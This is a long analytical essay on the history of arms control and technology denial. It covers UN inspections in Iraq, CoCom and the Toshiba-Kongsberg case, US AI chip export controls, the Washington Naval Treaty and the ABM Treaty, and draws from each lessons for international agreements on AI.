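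The inspectors uncovered a nuclear programme much larger than American intelligence had known about before the war, and supervised the destruction of hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents. They also exposed a biological weapons programme inside apparently civilian plants. Smithson cites this discovery as evidence against the common belief that biological inspections cannot work.

The inspectors' share of the credit for exposing Iraq's biological weapons programme is debatable. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of most of the programme to the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, in August 1995. But Iraq had admitted making biological agents the month before, after inspectors found that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. It admitted putting the agents into bombs and missile warheads only after the defection. The inspectors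 had found the programme, but it took them four years, even with powers that no country would grant voluntarily, and they still needed a defector to learn how far it had gone.

Inspectors also struggled to establish that Iraq's weapons were gone. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without inspectors present or complete records, so it could not later prove what it had done. By 1996 it had suspended its remaining programmes, although Saddam planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies still assumed that the programmes existed. They had little direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden things so well before that the lack of evidence did not reassure them.

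Iraq's behaviour seemed to confirm their suspicions, since it went on obstructing inspectors after it had little left to hide. Coe and Vaynman, who draw heavily on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam lived in the palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors also needed to question staff of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, but the same office provided his bodyguards. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to sites like these. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime.

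Koblentz found no evidence for another common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. But Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had feared inspectors would show Iran where Iraq was weak, and that this had worried him more than the American reaction. He was a prisoner with reasons to shape his story. Even if he was telling the truth, his motive was still fear of what inspections would reveal, in this case to Iran.

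The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included Saddam's security services. Inspectors returned in November 2002, carried out about 700 inspections and found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. Its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, then concluded that Iraq had no such weapons.

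Coe and Vaynman treat that search as proof that thorough inspection was possible at modest cost. But the Iraq Survey Group worked in an occupied country, after Saddam's government had fallen and with many of his officials in custody. Its experience is strong evidence for their argument that enough access to satisfy Washington would have endangered the regime, but weaker evidence that any deal with Saddam still in power could have provided such access.

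They also conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up fully and there would have been no war. This is less convincing, because in the model A must reward B for not arming, and the United States was offering Iraq very little for complying. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official policy. Saddam had reason to expect that openness would make him easier to overthrow and that the United States would still try to do it.

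### Easier to impose, more dangerous to accept

Defeated countries had received inspectors before Iraq did. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including some that a winner imposed on a weaker enemy. After the First World War, Allied officers supervised Germany's disarmament so closely that Britain and France thought the system worked. Yet Britain refused inspections of its own forces in the early 1930s. The Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know.

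Inspection carries different dangers for the two sides when one is much stronger. Inspectors from the weaker state might learn how the leader's technology works and help their own country catch up, as American officials feared in 2001. Inspectors from the stronger state might learn which buildings to bomb or which officers to recruit, and their government has the means to act on what they learn. The same visit can therefore raise WoA much further when A is strong. A large gap in power helps A force inspections on B, but it also gives B more reason to resist them.

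A weaker state may still gain from being inspected if it has protection. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections could show Moscow they were not building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe stress that inspecting nuclear sites revealed little about the rest of the country's forces. West Germany also had an American nuclear guarantee, whereas Iraq had no such protector.

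In principle, neutral inspectors could report whether a state was complying and nothing else, but both sides have to believe that no spy has joined them, and UNSCOM's experience makes that harder to believe. Another solution is to keep inspectors away from the most sensitive places. The 2015 nuclear deal gave them extensive access to Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this limit on access because complete access might have helped the United States choose targets, and Iran would probably have refused it.

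A gap of that kind is tolerable when hidden work would take a long time to change the balance of power. As B's potential gain from hidden work grows, A needs more access to feel safe, and B has to reveal more to a rival that may already be stronger. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same dead zone as biotechnology, so inspectors checking how a country trains its AI systems could also learn a good deal about its army and companies.

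## Enforcing denial: CoCom and today's AI chip controls

A leader that cannot inspect its rival, or will not admit the rival's inspectors, can instead try to deny the rival a technology. The United States and its allies did this to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, and since 2022 the United States has tried to deny China the chips that train AI models. Such a regime depends on its suppliers' cooperation, and any supplier can profit by selling what the others withhold.

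### A committee without a treaty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) followed an American export law of 1949 and began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Its members came to include Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade (Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year (Wrubel, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, 1989).

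CoCom members kept three secret lists, covering nuclear goods, weapons, and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An item could go on the dual-use list if its main purpose was to make or use weapons, if it contained know-how that would give significant military help, or if it would fill a gap in Soviet arms production that Moscow was unlikely to fill alone.

CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous. A company that wanted to sell a listed item applied to its own government, which then asked the committee for an exception if it favoured the sale. The other members had 18 days to decide and could take two more weeks. For the less sensitive half of the dual-use list, each government could decide alone.

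On paper, then, every member could veto every other member's most sensitive sales. But each government judged for itself whether a sale needed the committee's approval, so the veto covered only what governments chose to report. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath asked to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Washington refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. The French had never asked for permission and would not admit selling any presses, so the committee rejected the American request, and Cyril Bath lost the business even though it had followed the rules.

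Each country's own customs service and police enforced the controls, and CoCom had no penalties for a member that broke the rules. Exporters could ask the buyer's government to certify that goods had arrived and would not go elsewhere without permission. But goods often reached the Soviet bloc through neutral countries outside the committee, such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland. The members' efforts also varied greatly. In 1987 the US Commerce Department's export licensing office had 488 people, while Norway had six officials for the same work.

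### Why allies sold, and what held them back

A coalition member that makes a forbidden sale keeps all the profit but bears only part of the damage to the coalition's security. Suppose a sale earns the seller 10 and does 30 in damage, spread evenly across 15 members. The seller loses 2 and comes out 8 ahead, while the other 14 lose 28 between them. If every member makes one such sale, each earns 10 and loses 30. All would be better off if nobody sold, but whatever the others do, each member does better by selling.

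A penalty can change this calculation. If the seller has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 40 to deter the sale. If the seller expects another country to supply the Soviets anyway, refusing to sell protects nobody, and the penalty must exceed 50. One member's cheating therefore makes the next member harder to deter.

CoCom's actual members also had unequal stakes in trade with the East. According to figures Wrubel cites, it made up 1.7% of American exports but 2–6% of the total trade of the larger Western European countries. European governments also hoped that trade would improve relations with Moscow.

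In the early years, American aid helped hold the coalition together. The Battle Act of 1951 denied aid to any country that let strategic goods reach the communist bloc, but this threat weakened as Western Europe recovered and needed less help. Washington also claimed authority over American goods after they left the country, and over some foreign products with American parts. No other member made such claims, and several saw them as an attack on their sovereignty.

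The United States found the limits of this power after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. The Reagan administration imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies supplying a pipeline for Soviet gas. European governments had agreed with the United States to keep military technology from Moscow, but not to punish it over Poland. They told the companies to honour their contracts, and the sanctions did the Soviet Union almost no harm.

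CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when it restricted a fairly narrow list of militarily important goods. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such lists tend to grow, because most advanced technology has some military use and politicians fear being blamed for the exports they approve. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979 with trucks from a factory that had Western equipment, Washington pressed its allies for broader controls. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The allies resented the sales they lost with each addition to the list.

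### Exceptions, spies and dummy companies

During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom's members, including the United States, asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their missiles. The United States had pressed hardest for the rules, and when it sought exceptions, other members did the same and some stopped seeking approval.

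The Soviet Union also used espionage to get technology it could not buy. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB officers were working on acquiring foreign technology, roughly sixty of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. Much of what outsiders know about this effort comes from documents code-named Farewell, which originated inside the KGB directorate responsible for it.

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), Soviet weapons industries issued more than 3,500 requests each year for particular Western equipment or documents, and about a third were met. Soviet intelligence services and their Eastern European partners supplied about 90% of the items that Moscow rated most significant. In one case, documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved Soviet designers an estimated five years.

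Export controls could not have stopped spies from copying documents, but a second Soviet programme sought the kind of goods that CoCom was supposed to block. It used dummy companies, false licences and professional smugglers to acquire more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. The Pentagon attributed Soviet progress in the field largely to these purchases, and estimated that the Western lead had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985.

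That estimate is less reliable than it looks. The CIA seems to have written the paper, since Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told a recipient in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that the paper's "graphics and style" might look familiar. A secret CIA study from six months earlier, *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), was subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up". A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general and up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of trade security, gave still other figures in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*.

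| Source of estimate | Period | Field | Lead over the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Bryen | 1981–82 | Microelectronics and computers | About 18 months |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| CIA | 1985 | Computers | 3 to more than 10 years, depending on the component |
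| Bryen | 1988 | Microelectronics and computers | 7–9 years |

These officials measured somewhat different things and had reasons to bias their estimates. The 1985 paper was an argument for tighter controls, while Bryen was defending the results of controls he ran. The gap in microelectronics probably narrowed a good deal in the 1970s, but nobody could measure it to within a year or two.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

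In the late Cold War, the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American sailor, that the US Navy could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Smoother propellers are quieter, but cutting them requires a large milling machine that moves along several axes at once. CoCom banned the sale of machines with more than two axes.

In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million, with the trading house C. Itoh as broker. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided them.

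Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting two-axis machines for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told its government that the computers were for simpler equipment. Neither government checked. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that each machine was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes, and that all four went to a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, disguised as drilling equipment.

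Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips over 18 months to install the first four machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Western intelligence apparently noticed nothing until 1985. According to Japanese officials, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager then tried to blackmail the companies and, when they did not pay, wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had worked out from a series of clues that the sale had taken place. An American newspaper made the story public in April 1987.

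Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. France defended its sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been in fashion, and that CoCom "did not work very well". The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports Toshiba's claim that the French company Forest Line might have been the first to sell such machines to Moscow.

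Toshiba had an obvious reason to blame someone else, but Norwegian police found evidence of a wider trade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, they found that 140 of Kongsberg's control devices had reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984. Most went through companies in other European countries, which fitted them to their own machines. In 1988 French authorities announced the arrest of four people, including Forest Line's president, in a case involving machines that could make aircraft parts.

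Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year and stopped C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. The chairman and president of its parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80.

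Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban imports from both parent companies for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that the ban would make allies less willing to cooperate, and American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied against it. Congress passed a milder law in 1988. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, but barred the parent companies only from US government contracts, with exceptions.

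The threat had worked because Toshiba had much to lose. Its subsidiary earned about $28 million from the two Soviet sales, while the group sold about $2.3 billion of goods a year in the United States. A company with no American business would have had little to fear. The United States also needed many of the goods it was threatening to ban, which is one reason the final penalties were smaller.

The damage is hard to establish. Estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and one Pentagon official said the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. But the shipyard had installed only two of the machines by December 1983, so any earlier improvement must have had another cause, and the Soviets were also making their own advances in submarine design.

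### Did CoCom work?

CoCom aimed only to preserve a Western technological lead. It did not prevent the Soviet Union from becoming or remaining a military equal of the United States, but the economist Philip Hanson, whose study of the subject Lind and Mastanduno consider authoritative, concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

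Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Soviet managers earned rewards for meeting production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment could make them miss one. Factories had few direct links with other industries that might have supplied parts or adopted their ideas. Hanson found that managers at one chemical plant made British exporters expand the instruction "open valve A" to include how many hands to use and how many times to turn it.

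Copying also kept the Soviet Union behind. Its engineers closely copied an Intel microprocessor, but Western companies had newer chips by the time the copy was in production. A country that relies on copying must repeat the effort for every new generation of chips.

This explanation is persuasive, but the two causes were connected. A legal buyer gets training, repairs and spare parts along with a machine, while a smuggler often gets only the machine. The Toshiba sale was unusually valuable partly because engineers came with it. CoCom therefore made a weak industrial system's problems worse, and would probably have done less harm to a country better able to make its own replacements. Two-thirds of Soviet requests went unmet in a given year, which also suggests that Western controls and security had some effect, as the Pentagon's paper acknowledged.

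CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and no declared target. Members share a list of sensitive goods and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself what to sell. Russia has obstructed updates to the list, and China is not a member. When the United States decided to restrict China's access to AI chips, it had no committee like CoCom to work through.

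### What the chip controls cover

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned unlicensed sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The first rules restricted chips based on their processing speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with versions whose slower connections made them legal to sell. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 the administration changed the performance limits to cover Nvidia's modified chips. It also required licences for sales to 43 more countries, to make it harder to send chips to China through them.

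In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls. It also extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Some of the new provisions could cover a foreign-made machine that contained just one American chip.

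Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "high fence" around a "small yard". A former official told Lind and Mastanduno that he fought every day to stop the yard from growing. As with CoCom, each gap Chinese buyers found became a reason to extend the controls to more goods or countries.

AI chip technology is easier to control than most of what was on CoCom's lists, because so few companies can make it. ASML of the Netherlands is the only producer of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and almost every chip in the world depends on some American tools or software. The politics are harder, because China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10% of CoCom members' total. China can also retaliate by cutting off minerals that these countries' industries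 need.

Without a common committee, the United States has negotiated with one government at a time. Chinese companies used the delay between American announcements and other countries' restrictions to stockpile equipment. A former official said that the Netherlands agreed to its limits only "under significant duress". Such pressure can also drive customers away. When the United States imposed similar controls on satellites, foreign companies designed American parts out of their products, and the American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

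### Smuggled chips and rented ones

A useful number of advanced chips can fit in a shoebox. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China after new controls that spring. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that it shows only that the smuggling is more than minor.

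The size of the goods may matter less than it seems, since Toshiba Machine shipped several 220-tonne machines by misdescribing them on a form. Chinese buyers also rely on paperwork, using dummy companies that they can set up in days but that investigators may need years to expose. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory has been under American restrictions for decades, yet it bought American chips openly sold by Chinese online shops.

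Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China, by renting time on them over the internet. In 2023 they could legally rent Nvidia's restricted chips from American cloud providers. CoCom never faced this problem on any significant scale, because a shipyard needed physical access to a machine that could make submarine propellers.

The Commerce Department restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption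 for companies based in the United States.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. A Chinese company could hide behind a foreign subsidiary or spread its work over many data centres, and officials will have to decide how much computing counts as significant. But a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to its chips, which an exporter cannot do once the chips have shipped.

### Selling some chips after all

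The United States has also loosened its controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in exchange for China relaxing its controls on critical minerals. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy accordingly the next month.

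Such sales earn money for American companies and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. But they are hard to explain to a Dutch or Japanese company that gave up its own sales to China for security reasons. Washington's exceptions caused the same problem for CoCom in the 1970s.

China has meanwhile been building a substitute industry. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, used older ASML machines to make advanced processors for Huawei, including the Ascend 910B AI chip, though a smaller share of its chips worked than of those made in the leading Taiwanese factories. Huawei is developing its own chipmaking equipment at a centre with about 30,000 employees. By 2025 Huawei and other companies were increasingly training AI models on Chinese-made chips alone. Larger numbers of weaker chips can do much of the same work, but they cost more and use more electricity. One expert estimated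 that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips to match 1,000 of the H100s available to an American company.

Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. They point to DeepSeek, whose R1 model rivalled leading American systems in January 2025 despite using fewer and weaker chips. Scarcity gives engineers a reason to economise, but DeepSeek trained on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Its success is stronger evidence that the first rules were too loose than that tighter rules would fail. China also remains well behind the United States in total computing capacity, though the controls are only one cause.

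Their comparison with the Soviet Union is the stronger part of their argument. The Soviet Union, CoCom's target, had great trouble using the foreign technology it obtained. Chinese companies, by contrast, compete in world markets and have repeatedly absorbed and improved foreign technology, as they did with solar panels and batteries. Denial is therefore likely to delay China's progress in advanced chips by some years, but less likely to leave it permanently behind.

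### What denial does to restraint

Delaying a rival even temporarily could help restraint, because the leader could pause for longer to work on safety without losing its lead. But the leader has to want to pause, and the United States used the lead that CoCom protected to build better weapons. An American government could likewise use extra time in AI to get further ahead.

Denying China chips could also make it a safer partner in an agreement, but make the United States less willing to sign one. In the earlier worked example, if a chip shortage cuts the laggard's chance of breakout from 20% to 10%, the prize needed to tempt it to cheat rises from about 113 to about 197. But if denial also raises the leader's chance of winning the race each period from 10% to 20%, the prize at which the leader would refuse to sign falls from about 72 to about 61.

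The controls may also make the lagging side doubt the leader's intentions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the restricted products "super intelligence" chips and says the United States is committed to continued leadership in the field. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to win the race, and then see an American proposal for mutual limits as part of that plan. Soviet leaders had a similar suspicion about the Baruch Plan.

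The United States could instead offer China more chips in exchange for limits on how it uses them. Some State Department officials in the Carter years wanted a similar trade, easing technology controls in return for Soviet agreement to arms control. Lind and Mastanduno warn that bargaining with controls defeats their purpose, and the H20 episode supports them, since Washington reportedly gave up a security measure for minerals. Trading chips for verified limits on AI would be different, because the United States would gain security directly in return.

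Both sides of such a trade would face a commitment problem. Once China had the chips, the United States could not take them back if China broke its promise. If China accepted inspections first, Washington could reimpose the controls after learning what it wanted. Small deliveries tied to small steps would limit what either side could lose, although inspectors would still have to account for chips already smuggled into China.

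The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve, just as Kissinger had little left to trade by the time he sought limits on multiple-warhead missiles. American chips are worth most to China while it cannot make enough good ones itself, which is also when the United States has the strongest reason to withhold them.

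## How agreements end when one side's prospects change

Most arms control treaties let a member leave after giving notice, so a state that no longer wants an agreement does not have to cheat. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty this way in the 1930s, when it was the weaker power and wanted an empire. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when it was far stronger than Russia.

### Why the strongest shipbuilder accepted limits

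After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned new battleships. President Wilson proposed adding more than 50 major warships, enough to overtake the British navy, and Japan's naval budget grew nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan also made large cuts.

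Five powers signed a treaty in February 1922 limiting aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The limits below come from the Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), and the figures for ships given up come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

| | Capital ships given up (tons) | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
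|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 771,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 591,000 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 415,000 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | – | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | – | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The limits for the three largest navies were in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years.

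According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the United States had the resources to outbuild any competitor, but neither its leaders nor its citizens wanted the contest. The country was in a recession, and Hughes knew that Congress would not pay for a large fleet. He was giving up a lead that American shipyards could have delivered but Congress probably would not have funded.

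Japan and Britain still took American capacity seriously. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60% because its navy concluded it could not compete in numbers. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who thought that "it will be to our advantage to keep them tied down". The trailing side can gain a lot from an unequal limit if the leading side would otherwise pull further ahead.

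In return for Japan's lower ratio, the United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan's smaller fleet was then unlikely to threaten the American coast, and the American fleet would struggle to operate near Japan. Each country accepted limits because the other could not easily attack it, which is almost the opposite of mutual vulnerability.

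The American motive may not carry over to AI. Battleships cost taxpayers money and earned none, so limiting them saved money. AI companies expect to make a profit, and a government that limits them gives up income as well as power.

### The race moves to smaller ships

The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, provided each stayed under 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. The navies therefore competed in cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan built heavy cruisers that were faster and better armed than American ones, and intended them as substitutes for battleships. The limits also encouraged navies to turn unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, including the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

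A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 did. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, Japan could have 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers to America's 180,000, and 100,450 tons of light cruisers to America's 143,500. Japan kept its limit of 60% of America's tonnage in heavy cruisers and won the 70% it had originally wanted in light ones.

Costlow treats this shift as a lesson against arms control. But the powers scrapped many battleships, and Coe and Vaynman note that they spent less on large warships for over a decade. A limit on training compute would probably have a similar effect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under such a limit through better data and algorithms.

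The parties could count capital ships without inspectors, but the British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) lists several ships that exceeded the limits: Italy's Trento and Zara cruisers and Littorio battleships, and the French battleships *Richelieu* and *Jean Bart*. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that Japan also cheated on its naval commitments. An overweight ship could carry more armour or bigger engines, but a few thousand extra tons did not change which navy was strongest.

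### Japan gives notice

The treaty was to last at least until the end of 1936. Any party could end it for all parties on that date by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline.

Saito explained in a note accompanying the notice, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and all had refused. Saito promised that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that two years remained for negotiation. He argued that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal fleets. The talks failed, and in 1937 and 1938 Japan began building two 25,000-ton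 aircraft carriers.

Japan's aims had changed since 1922. It had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its leaders thought, probably correctly, that naval limits would get in the way of an empire. Many of its naval officers had hated the ratio from the start.

Leaving the treaty had also become less risky for Japan. In 1921 Japan had feared an American building programme, but for years afterwards Congress declined to build even the ships the treaty allowed. The 1968 study suggests that President Roosevelt might have made Japan reconsider in 1935 by threatening a new naval race, if American public opinion had let him. The United States could still outbuild Japan, but its threat to do so was no longer believable.

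Washington made little use of the two years' warning. Its 1936 plans aimed to reach the old treaty limits only in 1942. Once the United States did start to build, Japan had a reason to attack early. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that the US Navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight. Fearon describes this fear of decline in his account of preventive war.

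Costlow partly blames the treaty for the American fleet being well below its limits, because Congress put off building ships that later agreements might have banned. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, instead blamed Congress, the president and the public. Stimson has the better case, since a treaty limit doesn't stop a country from building when its fleet is well below that limit. But hopes for further limits may have given Congress an excuse to delay.

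### Why a shield can be dangerous

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Although these defences can't attack anyone, they can make attacking safer. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities. If the attacker can shoot down 90 of them, only ten get through, and a leader in a crisis might take that chance. The same defences would be almost useless to the victim, which would face hundreds of warheads at once. Fearing such an attack, each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

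The 1972 treaty therefore banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one. Not all the American officials who accepted it shared this reasoning. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics could produce a much better defence than the Soviet one, and wanted a dozen sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first stage only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Laird and Packard then decided that if Congress would not pay for a large American system, a treaty should at least prevent a large Soviet one.

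In 1971 American officials pressed for four American missile-defense sites to one Soviet site. Nixon eventually settled for equal numbers, but the Pentagon secured the right to keep testing and a clause allowing either country to withdraw, which the Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. As in 1922, a country with a technological lead accepted equality because its legislature would not pay to use that lead. This time some officials expected the United States to withdraw once the politics and technology improved.

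### A radar in the wrong place

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one deep inside could also help guide defensive missiles. Such radars take years to build, so they would be the slowest part of any secret nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983.

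The Reagan administration accused Moscow of a violation but stayed in the treaty. Egel and Vaynman point out that it also signed the 1987 missile treaty while the dispute was unresolved. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the rules and agreed to dismantle it.

The United States could safely wait six years because a radar alone cannot intercept missiles. The Soviet Union would still have needed large numbers of interceptors, which satellites would probably have detected, and American missiles could have overwhelmed a partial defence. A violation that brought a state close to a decisive advantage in AI would leave other states much less time to respond.

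### Why the United States left

By the late 1990s many American supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready, and countries such as North Korea were developing longer-range missiles. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow a limited defence, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw. He argued that the treaty prevented it from protecting itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

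The United States and Russia were still vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia was poor and militarily weak, but it had thousands of nuclear warheads. Two decades later, the United States had only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, while Russia had about 1,500 long-range warheads ready for use. Mutual vulnerability was therefore not enough to keep the United States in the treaty.

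Russia's ability to punish an American withdrawal had declined much more. In 1972 American officials had feared that the Soviet Union would build a large missile defence and that Congress would not fund one to match it, but in 2001 Russia could not afford to build one. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, then signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads with Bush three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. Russia's main immediate response was to abandon START II, which had not yet come into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

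Concern about smaller states was probably sincere, since Clinton had tried to amend the treaty for the same reason. It also suited officials who had always seen the treaty as temporary. The rival weakened, new threats emerged and the technology improved, all within about a decade, so we cannot tell from this case which change mattered most. But the case does show that a leader may leave an agreement because of countries outside it, even when its main rival is complying.

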